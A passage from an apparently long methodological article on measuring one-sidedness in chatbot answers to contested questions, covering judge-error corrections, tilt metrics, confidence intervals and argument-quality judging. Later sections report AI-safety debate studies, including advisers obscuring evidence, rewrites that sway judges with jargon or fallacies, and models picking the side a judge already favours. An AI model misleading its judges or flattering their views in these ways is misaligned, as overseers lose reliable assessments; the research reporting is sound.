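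[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of checks the judge has made, one for each key point in each answer. Among the checks that people have also labelled, the point was present in m₁ and absent in m₀. Having the judge read more answers shrinks only the first term.

Suppose people have labelled 100 present and 100 absent points on each side, or 400 in all, and the judge has scored so many answers that the first term is negligible. With a specificity of 95%, the corrected coverage would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the side in favour and 7 for the side against, and the gap between them would have a margin of about 7.5. The correction would remove the false nine-point lean, but a real lean of five points would be within the margin of error. Reducing the gap's margin to 3 points would take about 2,500 labels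 in all.

With eight key points per answer, someone has to read about 50 answers to produce 400 labels. But labels from the same answer aren't fully independent, so the real margins would be somewhat wider. Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the objections the judge misses, so extra labels are most useful there. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

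### Calibrating each side separately

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for both sides requires fewer labels, but it can widen a false gap between the sides. In the nuclear example, the average sensitivity is 87.5%. Using it for both sides would give a corrected coverage of 0.57/0.875 = 65% for one and 0.48/0.875 = 55% for the other, increasing the false gap from nine points to ten.

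In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of this when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with error rates shared by both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate. The same arithmetic applies to comparing sides of a debate.

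The trouble came from the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For Gemma's answers, the judge's J was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. Fiedler advises reporting J for each group and the difference between them. If J is low or the difference is large, the evaluator should weaken the claim rather than look for a correction that gives a better result.

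Another method, PPI++, begins with the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose people find 62% coverage in a sample of answers, while the judge finds 50% in that sample and 48% in the full set. The judge's figures suggest that coverage is slightly higher in the sample than in the full set, so the estimate moves down from 62%. The formula is

θ = h + λ(p_all − p_sample)

where h is the coverage that people found and the other two figures are the judge's. The weight λ is close to zero for a poor judge, which limits the harm it can do. With λ = 1, the estimate here would be 60%. PPI++ was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, although on the biology questions it put Gemma about 14 points ahead. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for yes-or-no verdicts.

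PPI++ requires people to label some of the answers under test. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can instead take its error rates from planted omissions, but only if the judge errs as often on those as on natural omissions. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that it may not. It therefore seems safer to label a random sample of real answers for both sides, and to use planted omissions only to decide whether a judge is good enough.

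Neither kind of omission helps if the evaluator measures the judge's sensitivity at the wrong level. The evaluator can't, for example, use a judge's success rate at flagging lopsided answers to correct its counts of individual key points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns of this mismatch and also describes a case in which the Rogan–Gladen correction failed. A judge checking AI agents that handled transactions flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and the formula gave an estimate of zero or less. A judge of arguments could likewise miss one particular objection every time and still have a respectable average sensitivity. Before correcting anything, the evaluator should therefore check that the judge finds each key point in the complete answers from the planted test.

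## Turning the findings into a score

Once the judge has passed its checks, the evaluator knows which key points each response asserts, dismisses or leaves out. Comparing two models by reading thousands of these records is impractical, so the evaluator has to turn them into a score. The same response can look balanced or badly lopsided depending on how the evaluator calculates that score.

### A yes-or-no score

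The simplest score comes from Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*. It counts an answer as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement on each side:

one-sided = 0 if the answer contains both a pro and a con statement, and 1 otherwise

The researchers applied it to AI search engines and to "deep research" agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report with citations. They asked 168 debate questions, all worded towards one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5 split each answer into statements and sorted them into those that agreed with the question's slant, those that disagreed and those that were neutral. The results date from August 2025:

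| System | One-sided answers | One-sided and very confident | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 142 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 53 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 35 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 24 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 37 |

The researchers call a rate of one-sided answers problematic if it is 40% or higher, so every system failed. But the questions were leading, which invites one-sided answers. GPT-5 deep research argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should have one, and against a ban when asked why we should not. Its rate of 54.7% would be much more worrying if the questions had been neutral.

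The score also doesn't distinguish a token objection from balanced coverage. A report on nuclear power with 142 statements, all in favour, would score 1. Adding "Some people worry about the cost" would lower the score to 0, the same as for a report with 71 statements on each side. An answer made up entirely of neutral statements scores 1, although it favours neither side.

Longer answers should pass more often. If each statement had a 5% chance of opposing the question's slant, an answer with 10 statements would contain no opposition 60% of the time, and one with 50 statements only 8% of the time. In practice, length hasn't helped much. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the test and found that three search engines gave one-sided answers to between 50% and 80% of the debate questions. Perplexity gave the longest answers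 and was the most one-sided of the three.

The binary score is therefore most useful as a screen. On a neutral question, a score of 1 usually means a whole side is missing, provided the judge labelled the statements correctly. The researchers checked the judge's confidence ratings against people's, but report no such check of its pro and con labels. A score of 0 gives almost no information about how well the answer treated the other side.

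### Five finer measures

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan replace the single verdict with five measures. They turned the 28 ArgKP topics into neutral questions and asked eight models each question five times at each of six length settings: a maximum of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or no limit. Two models refused some questions, about prostitution and choosing a baby's sex, which left 6,645 of the 6,720 responses.

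Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every response in three passes. It first decided whether each key point was asserted, dismissed or absent, then labelled each sentence's function, and then assigned each word in the argument sentences to a key point or some other role. Two people checked 200 items from each pass. On the first pass, the judge's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.90 and 0.89, compared with 0.85 between the two people. On the second pass, it was 0.79 and 0.84, compared with 0.80. On the third pass, the two people saw the judge's labels and accepted 88% to 89% of them. This is a weaker test because it is easier to agree with a label after seeing it.

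#### Coverage

For each key point a, let r(a) be the share of a model's runs that assert it. A model's coverage of a topic is the average of r(a) over the topic's key points, and its overall score is its average coverage across topics. Coverage rises with length, so comparing models that write different amounts can mislead. Under the 1,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881 words on average and Grok 4 wrote 280, and Claude's coverage was 8.7 percentage points higher. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared responses of similar length.

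#### From coverage to tilt

Coverage alone doesn't show which side a model favours. To find out, add up r(a) over the key points on one side to get A, and over those on the other side to get B. The raw tilt is

D = (A − B) / (A + B)

The raw tilt, D, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two totals are equal. The first side's share of everything asserted is (1 + D)/2, so a raw tilt of 0.4 means a 70:30 split. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan describe their tilt in words, as an average that counts one side's key points as positive and the other's as negative. A plain average could never exceed a model's coverage, but some of their figures do. Dividing by each topic's total and then averaging over topics reproduces the baselines they report, so anyone repeating the study should probably use this form.

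The reference set may itself have more points on one side. Its own tilt, D₀, comes from the same formula with every key point counted once. The corrected figure is

tilt = D − D₀

(Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan use "tilt" for D and call the corrected figure the gap to the baseline.)

The correction treats a response as fair if every *key point* has the same chance of being asserted, an idea of fairness that an evaluator might not share. ArgKP has five points in favour of ending affirmative action and three against, so D₀ is (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25 towards ending it. A response that asserts all eight points has a corrected tilt of 0. A response that asserts three points on each side has a corrected tilt of −0.25, as if it favoured keeping the policy. An evaluator who thinks each *side* deserves equal treatment should use the uncorrected figure.

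#### Priority

Priority measures which arguments a model keeps as space runs short. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan adapted a method from Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, who had models summarise texts at several lengths and treated what stayed in the shorter summaries as what the model considered important. For contested questions, each key point goes into one of four tiers, according to how often the model asserts it when limited to 50, 100, 150 and 200 words:

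| Tier | Rule, with five runs at each length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Core | asserted in at least three runs at every length | 3 |
| Contextual | asserted in at least three runs at some lengths | 2 |
| Marginal | asserted at least once, but never in three runs | 1 |
| Absent | never asserted | 0 |

The priority tilt uses the same formula as before, with these weights in place of r(a). The 1,000-word limit is no use here because every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much with it as with no limit, presumably taking it as a target.

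The size of the core tier partly reflects how consistent a model's choice of arguments is between runs, not only how selective the model is. Core points made up 13.4% to 22.2% of key points, depending on the model, and models whose choice of arguments varied more between runs had fewer of them (a correlation of −0.85). The direction of the priority tilt is safer to interpret, because it stayed the same for every model under three other sets of weights.

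#### Space, order and commitment

*Elaboration* is the share of a response's words that go to each key point. Some words serve two points at once, so the formula divides them:

S(a) = (words that express only a) + (a's equal share of any words it shares with other points)

λ(a) = S(a) / (words in the whole response)

In the sentence "Reactors emit no carbon and run all night," three words express only the point about emissions ("emit no carbon"), three express only the point about steady supply ("run all night"), and "Reactors" is split between the two. Each point therefore gets 3 + ½ = 3.5 words, or 1.75% of a 200-word response. "And" counts toward neither point, as do hedges such as "might". For the elaboration tilt, A and B are the sums of λ(a) for each side, including dismissed points.

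*Position* is the side that the first argument supports.

*Assertion asymmetry* measures how much a response's dismissals change the division of space. It is the elaboration tilt calculated from asserted points only, minus the tilt calculated with dismissed points included. A response that dismisses nothing scores 0.

None of these measures records which side the response recommends. Sentences that state a verdict took up 10.2% of Grok 4's words and 23.0% of Qwen3.7-Plus's. A response could give both sides equal space, then say that the country should build the reactors, and still score as balanced on all five measures. An evaluator using them should record the verdict separately.

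### What the eight models scored

To combine topics as different as school uniforms and austerity, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan placed the two sides of each topic on political axes. The social axis runs from libertarian (more personal freedom) to authoritarian (more collective authority), and the economic axis from left to right. Two language models did the labelling, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed. The social axis applies to 19 topics and the economic axis to nine. These are the corrected tilts, with positive numbers for libertarian and left:

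| Model | Coverage, social | Coverage, economic | Priority, social | Priority, economic | Elaboration, social | Elaboration, economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
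| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Before the baseline correction, every model tilts libertarian and left on all three measures. After the correction, 47 of the 48 figures still tilt the same way. The exception is Grok 4's economic coverage, where the raw tilt of +0.015 is smaller than the baseline of +0.063.

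The measures rank the models similarly but not identically, with pairwise correlations of 0.48 to 0.81. Gemini has the largest social tilt on coverage and priority but only the fifth largest on elaboration. Coverage and priority correlate most strongly, as expected, since both use the same verdicts on the same short responses. Even whether the models tilt more on social or economic issues depends on the measure, with the social tilt larger on coverage and priority and the economic tilt larger on elaboration.

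On the social axis, argument order and dismissals both lean libertarian. The first argument was libertarian in 62.5% of responses on average, and in more than half for every model. Responses dismissed their opening argument 9.6% of the time when it was authoritarian and 2.0% when it was libertarian. Assertion asymmetry was libertarian for all eight models. On the economic axis, it shifted left for six models and very slightly right for the other two, Claude and Grok 4.

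### How far to believe the economic result

The economic tilt may partly come from how ArgKP words its topics. On six of the nine economic topics, such as "We should subsidize journalism", the left-wing side supports the proposal. A model with no political leaning would look left-wing if it tended to favour whatever proposal it was asked about.

Models seem to have some tendency to support whatever is proposed. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by language models and people on public debates with two clear sides. The models' essays supported the proposition 56.1% of the time and opposed it 34.5% of the time, while people's essays supported it 49.7% of the time and opposed it 43.1%. If a model had a tilt of h towards every proposal, its economic tilt would be (6h − 3h)/9, or h/3. The average economic tilt on coverage is about 0.12, so h would have to be about 0.35 to explain all of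 it. That seems too large, but this tendency could easily explain part of the result.

A tendency to begin with the case for the proposal could explain all of the result on order. A model that always began that way would put the left-wing argument first in 67% of responses. The observed figure was 57.3%, which looks like a lean if it is compared with 50%.

The social axis doesn't have this problem, because the libertarian side supports the proposal on 10 topics and opposes it on 9. Anyone building a new test should aim for a similarly even split, or ask every question in both directions ("Should we abolish...?" and "Should we keep...?").

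Eight models leaning the same way is weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations, because all of them answered the same questions and models tend to produce the same arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, 3.4% of the models' main arguments in one set of debates were unique within their debate, compared with 65.3% of people's.

The instructions may have enlarged the tilts on both axes. Even with no word limit, the prompt included the other writing instructions from the *Washington Post*'s test, where they made one-sided answers more common. The direction of the social lean is well supported, but the lean could be smaller in ordinary conversations.

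Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan are also cautious about the size of their tilts, which depends on the list of key points and on the value each measure gives a point. They therefore interpret only the direction, the order of the models and the distance from the baseline. They acknowledge as limits that their topics are all in English, come from a single source and include few economic ones, and that they rely on one judge. They don't assess whether the favoured arguments are good.

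### One response, scored every way

Suppose a model writes 200 words on whether to build nuclear power stations, and the reference set has five key points on each side. The response:

- opens with a point in favour and asserts four such points, in 90 words;
- asserts one point against, in 15 words;
- mentions two more points against, in 35 words, only to dismiss them.

The other 60 words are introduction, connecting words and a verdict. With five points on each side, the baseline is 0, so no correction is needed.

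The evaluator can't work out priority from a single response, so suppose they have also run the question at the four short lengths. Two of the points in favour are core, two are contextual and one is marginal, for a total weight of 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 11. One of the points against is contextual, two are marginal and two are absent, for a total of 4.

| Measure | For | Against | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
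| Binary score | present | present | "not one-sided" |
| Coverage, dismissed points counted | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Coverage, asserted points only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Share of argument words, dismissed points counted | 64% | 36% | 0.29 |
| Share of argument words, asserted points only | 86% | 14% | 0.71 |
| Assertion asymmetry | – | – | 0.43 |
| Priority | 11 | 4 | 0.47 |
| First argument | yes | no | – |

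The same 200-word response can be rated "not one-sided", mildly tilted at 0.14 or heavily tilted at 0.71. Most of this range comes from whether dismissed points are counted. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan exclude them from coverage but include them in elaboration, so the response scores 0.60 on coverage and 0.29 on elaboration. If both measures count dismissals, or both exclude them, the model is less fair with space than with its choice of arguments. The 0.60 and 0.29 alone could lead a reader to conclude the opposite, because the two measures treat dismissals differently.

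A single label can also change the score substantially. If the judge had marked one of the dismissed points as asserted, coverage against would double to 0.4 and the tilt would fall from 0.60 to 0.33. People often disagree about what counts as a dismissal, so the evaluator should publish coverage both with and without dismissed points.

Each side's coverage should appear next to the tilt. A response with coverage of 0.4 for one side and 0.1 for the other has the same tilt as this one, 0.60, but gives half as many arguments.

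### One number or several

Averaging the tilts is an easy way to produce the single score that buyers and newspapers prefer, but tilts in opposite directions cancel out. A model that mentions more left-wing arguments but gives more words to right-wing ones could average zero and look balanced on both measures.

Averaging can also hide a lean that appears in only one measure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran into a similar problem when looking for changes in small models' behaviour after training them on harmful advice. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, even though two had clearly shifted.

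It seems better to choose one main measure before seeing any results and publish the others beside it. For hidden partiality, the best main measure is probably the tilt in coverage, counting only asserted points, because it most closely reflects a missing counterargument. If a contract needs a pass mark, each measure should have its own limit, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

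Averaging over topics raises the same issue. If half of a model's responses have a tilt of +0.6 and half −0.6, the average is zero. This is reassuring about partiality, since the model doesn't consistently favour a side, but every reader still got a lopsided response. An evaluator who cares about what readers see should also average the tilts without their signs, so that +0.6 and −0.6 both count as 0.6. This second average will be above zero even for a model that picks its arguments at random, and it will be higher for short responses with few arguments, so it is only useful for comparing responses of about the same length.

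### Margins of error and the number of topics

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan report how much the tilts they measured varied between the five runs. Gemini's social tilt on elaboration had a standard deviation of 0.126, so its drop from first place to fifth may be due to chance. But repeating the runs can't show how much the tilts would vary with different topics.

The standard method appears in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions that the evaluator might have asked. Calculate one tilt for each topic, averaged over its runs. If s is the standard deviation of these tilts and n is the number of topics, then

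standard error = s / √n

and the 95% confidence interval is roughly the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The sample size n has to be the number of topics. Five runs on each of 28 topics give 140 responses, but responses on the same topic resemble each other. If all five responses on each topic were identical, using n = 140 would make the interval √5, or about 2.2, times too narrow. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one. Responses to different wordings of one question also resemble each other, so Kaplan treats all the paraphrases of a question as a single unit.

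With few topics, 1.96 is too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and shows it giving impossible intervals with 20 questions. The problem is worst for percentages. If a model passes all 20 questions, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 84% to 100%. For an average tilt, replacing 1.96 with the value from a t-distribution (2.31 for nine topics, 2.10 for 19) corrects most of the problem, as long as the topic tilts aren't severely skewed.

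The number of topics needed depends on s, which a pilot study can estimate. If s were 0.4, the nine economic topics would give a margin of 2.31 × 0.4/√9, or about ±0.31, which is larger than the average economic tilt on any of the three main measures. The 19 social topics would give a margin of about ±0.19, small enough to clearly distinguish the average social tilt of 0.35 on coverage from zero.

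To plan a new test, turn the formula around. For a margin of m,

n ≈ (1.96 × s / m)²

With s = 0.4, a margin of 0.1 takes a little over 60 topics and a margin of 0.05 takes about 250. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt of a given size, an evaluator can replace 1.96 with 2.8 and m with that size. Detecting a tilt of 0.2 takes just over 30 topics, and a tilt of 0.1 about 125. The 28 topics of ArgKP are therefore enough to detect a strong general tilt but not a slight one, and far too few for separate claims about health, immigration and tax.

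Comparing two models can take fewer topics than these figures suggest if both answer the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each topic and calculating the standard error of the differences. Some topics bring out a lean in almost any model, and subtraction removes that shared lean. If the two models' tilts have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5 across topics, pairing the scores this way halves the number of topics needed.

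A test with many measures will also produce some false alarms. Among 48 tilts for models with no lean, two or three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Holm's method guards against this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The smallest of the 48 p-values has to be below 0.05/48, the next below 0.05/47, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, applies this correction and calculates standard errors for grouped questions.

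Kaplan also suggests scoring two separate samples of the *same* model's answers as if they came from different models, a check that requires no statistics to understand. If the gap between the two scores is as large as the gap between two rival models, the test hasn't shown any difference between the rivals. In Kaplan's study, most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. However many questions there are, the correction for judge error still has to be made before calculating the confidence interval.

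Evaluators need to report the interval even when the measured tilt is close to zero. If the result is 0.02 with a margin of 0.15, a tilt much beyond 0.17 in one direction or 0.13 in the other is unlikely, but the evaluator hasn't shown that the model is balanced.

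## Judging how strongly each side is argued

Coverage scores give the same credit for the key point about cost to a response that mentions only that "reactors can be expensive" and to one that explains how recent stations opened years late and billions over budget. Word counts separate the two only by length. To find out whether a model argues one side better than the other, a person or another model has to judge how strong the arguments are.

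### What makes an argument strong

Theories of good argument go back to Aristotle. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed them and drew up a taxonomy, which is still the most commonly adopted one according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025). It divides quality into three parts, each with smaller parts of its own:

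- Cogency is whether the premises are believable, relevant to the conclusion and together enough to support it.
- Effectiveness is whether the argument persuades its audience, which depends on credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, style and order.
- Reasonableness is whether the argument helps to settle the dispute in a way that its audience can accept.

An argument can be persuasive without being well reasoned. "Would you want a reactor beside your child's school?" might win over a public meeting, but it has little to do with whether the country needs nuclear power. A judge asked only which side is "stronger" could rate either persuasiveness or reasoning, and the two can favour different sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured which positions models favoured, then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they favoured, but their arguments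 against those positions tended to get higher ratings for quality. The evaluator's instructions therefore have to specify what the judge should rate.

*Global sufficiency*, which falls under reasonableness, is the part of the taxonomy closest to argumentative balance. A case is globally sufficient if it "adequately rebuts those counter-arguments to it that can be anticipated". The restriction to foreseeable counterarguments matters because the number of possible ones is unlimited. The argument "Reactors cost too much, since the latest ones ran billions over budget" may give enough support for its conclusion, but it is globally sufficient only if it also rebuts the obvious reply that prices fall as builders gain experience.

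A one-sided text can score high for global sufficiency. For example, an answer that mentions the cost of reactors only to rebut that objection makes a more complete case for nuclear power than one that never mentions cost. The evaluator should therefore score the case for and the case against separately. The gap between the two scores will then show when a response rebuts the critics' objections but leaves out their replies.

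### How well people agree

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three raters score 320 short texts from a debate website, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), on all 15 parts of the taxonomy. Krippendorff's alpha for the two raters who agreed most was 0.51 for overall quality and 0.27 for global sufficiency, the second lowest of the 15.

All three raters agreed on the score for global sufficiency on 44.7% of the texts, more often than for any other quality. But few of the texts rebutted anything, so most got the lowest score and the raters would often have agreed by chance. Of the 304 texts that all three considered argumentative, 231 had a majority score of 1 and only one had a 3. The text that scored 3 opposed a ban on plastic water bottles and answered the objection about pollution by pointing out that compostable bottles were coming onto the market.

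The low alpha may be partly due to how few rebuttals the texts contained, rather than to the concept itself. Chatbots' answers contain more rebuttals, so raters might agree more when judging them. An evaluator can also make the question easier by asking whether the case answers each foreseeable counterargument in the reference set. Asking about one fact at a time helped Fox and colleagues' judges find omissions in clinical notes, and it may help here too. Raters also need to discuss some practice texts first. In a trial with seven raters and simpler guidelines, alpha did not exceed 0.22 for any quality.

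### LLM judges of debate speeches

For large tests, evaluators will want LLM judges to rate argument strength too. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 LLM judges on 631 opening speeches averaging about 600 words. Experienced debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older software produced the rest. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech in support of its topic, and the models answered the same question.

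To compare the models with people, the researchers replaced one member of each pair of human raters with a model and checked whether agreement fell. For some models it did not, and Qwen-72B agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did consistently worse, but a larger model could also do poorly, as OpenAI's o3 did.

The best model judges ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B and the human raters both gave the debaters' speeches about 4 on average. For speeches by GPT-2, a much older model, Qwen-72B's average was about 1.5, nearly two points below the human average. An evaluator can therefore rely more on a judge's ranking of two cases than on a minimum score such as "each side must score at least 3".

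Five of the best judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. GPT-4.1 may have argued better, but Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have rewarded style. GPT-4.1's speeches came in neat paragraphs with an introduction and a summary, while the debaters' were transcripts of people talking. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so the study can't show whether they were better argued.

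### What else sways a judge

The effect of length depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired answers with padded versions of the same answers. Three judges, including Llama, preferred the padded version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. When the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge correctly chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. If a model writes more for one side, a judge that favors padding would also rate that side's arguments as stronger, and so count the model's lean twice.

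The order of the arguments also matters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that the second speaker had an advantage when debaters took turns. The usual remedy is to show the judge both orders and combine the verdicts, but *Judging the Judges* found that this lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of deliberately misleading examples. The evaluator should test the remedy on some labelled cases before relying on it.

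A confident, expert-sounding tone may also help a weak case, at least with human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and picked the culprit. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, padding or fallacies, or to exploit the weight people give to first impressions. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 points on average. The estimate for jargon alone was 7.2 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. The researchers also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one LLM judge, so ordinary jargon may have less effect.

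The judge's own opinion can outweigh the arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief about the topic in its system prompt. With the true belief, it chose correctly 91.4% of the time before the debate and 93.4% after it. With the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, even though it had read the case for the right answer. GPT-5.2 also got worse with a false belief, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. A belief in a system prompt is partly an instruction to play a role, so debate might more easily shift an opinion that a model picked up in training.

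Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve these problems. According to *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), strong agreement between LLM judges of debates arises partly because they belong to the same model family. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. It is probably safest to use judges from several families and have them vote separately.

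### When the judge shares the model's lean

Even judges from different companies may lean the same way. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 political issues without knowing which model had written them. The ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got higher approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side. The gap was widest for GPT, at 0.72 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok's answers got nearly equal approval, at 0.61 and 0.60. The study measured people's approval of the models' answers, not how the models grade, but a model whose own answers lean one way may well grade with the same lean.

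A shared lean can hide an imbalance because a judge that is asked whether an answer is fair has to compare it with some idea of what a fair answer would look like. Let D be the answer's tilt and D_J the tilt that the judge believes the arguments deserve. The imbalance that the judge perceives is then

perceived imbalance = D − D_J

If an answer splits 70:30 in favour of nuclear power, its tilt is 0.4. A judge that also treats 70:30 as the split the arguments deserve would perceive an imbalance of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and rate the answer as fair. It would rate an evenly split answer as tilted 0.4 against nuclear power. Anthropic found that GPT-5 and Claude mostly agreed on which pairs of answers were even-handed, but a shared lean could have contributed to that agreement.

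The same lean can have the opposite effect if the judge scores the strength of each side instead. The judge will overrate arguments for the side it leans toward and underrate the others, which exaggerates any tilt toward that side. An evaluator who knows that the judge leans left therefore still needs to know which question it answered to tell whether a measured left-wing tilt is too high or too low.

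Judgements of global sufficiency have a similar weakness. If the graded model's output omits a foreseeable objection, a judge that tends to produce the same arguments may fail to detect the omission.

### Giving the judge an opponent

One remedy is to have an opponent point out what the response omitted. AI safety researchers have studied a similar arrangement as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. In a *consultancy*, the judge questions a single adviser, who in most studies is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Researchers compare the two setups to test whether an opponent helps the judge decide correctly.

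The early results depended on what the judge could see. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the passage containing the answer. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where nothing was hidden. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes the earlier successes to debaters revealing hidden evidence, and reports smaller gains over a single adviser in mathematics, coding and logic.

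Single advisers do harm much as one-sided answers do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges in one early experiment made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a 2024 experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), more capable advisers made things worse because judges agreed with them more often, even when the advisers were wrong.

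Two later studies measured accuracy before and after the exchange. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Carro and colleagues tested people and models on ten scientific and technological topics. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the debaters and the adviser.

| Judge and task | Debate | Single adviser |
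|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, ten topics | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ten topics | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2, ten topics | 84.8% → 90.4% | not tested |

People improved with debate in both studies and did not improve with a single adviser. The ten-topic result is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests, because the debate group happened to start almost ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which is within the margin of error for groups of only 80 to 90 people.

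The advantage mostly disappeared for the LLM judges in the table. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost several points with either arrangement. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading debates. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so an opponent's arguments added little and could mislead them.

These comparisons may also make debate look more effective than it is, since a real adviser would not normally be wrong half the time. The opponent may not need to rebut anything to help the judge. *Confirmation bias* mentions a study in which the strongest alternative to debate was giving the judge two separate advisers, one for each answer.

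These results suggest that an opponent would help human graders measure balance more than it would help LLM judges. A person may never have heard of the spent fuel problem, while a large model will have been trained on text about it, even if its own answers leave it out. An evaluator could therefore show human graders a short list of the strongest omitted points before asking whether a response is fair. If a model writes the list, the evaluator should assign the model a side, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models tended to choose the side the judge already favoured. However, debate experiments use questions with a right answer, so they may be an imperfect guide to judgements of fairness.

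### Judging each side's case separately

Another way to limit the effect of a judge's opinion is to have the judge rate each side separately. Sternlicht and colleagues' judges rated one speech at a time, but they knew which side it supported, so a judge that disliked the position could still have marked the speech down. Removing labels such as "pro" and "con" won't hide the side, because a judge can tell that an argument about cost overruns opposes building reactors.

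The evaluator can instead compare each case with another case for the *same* side:

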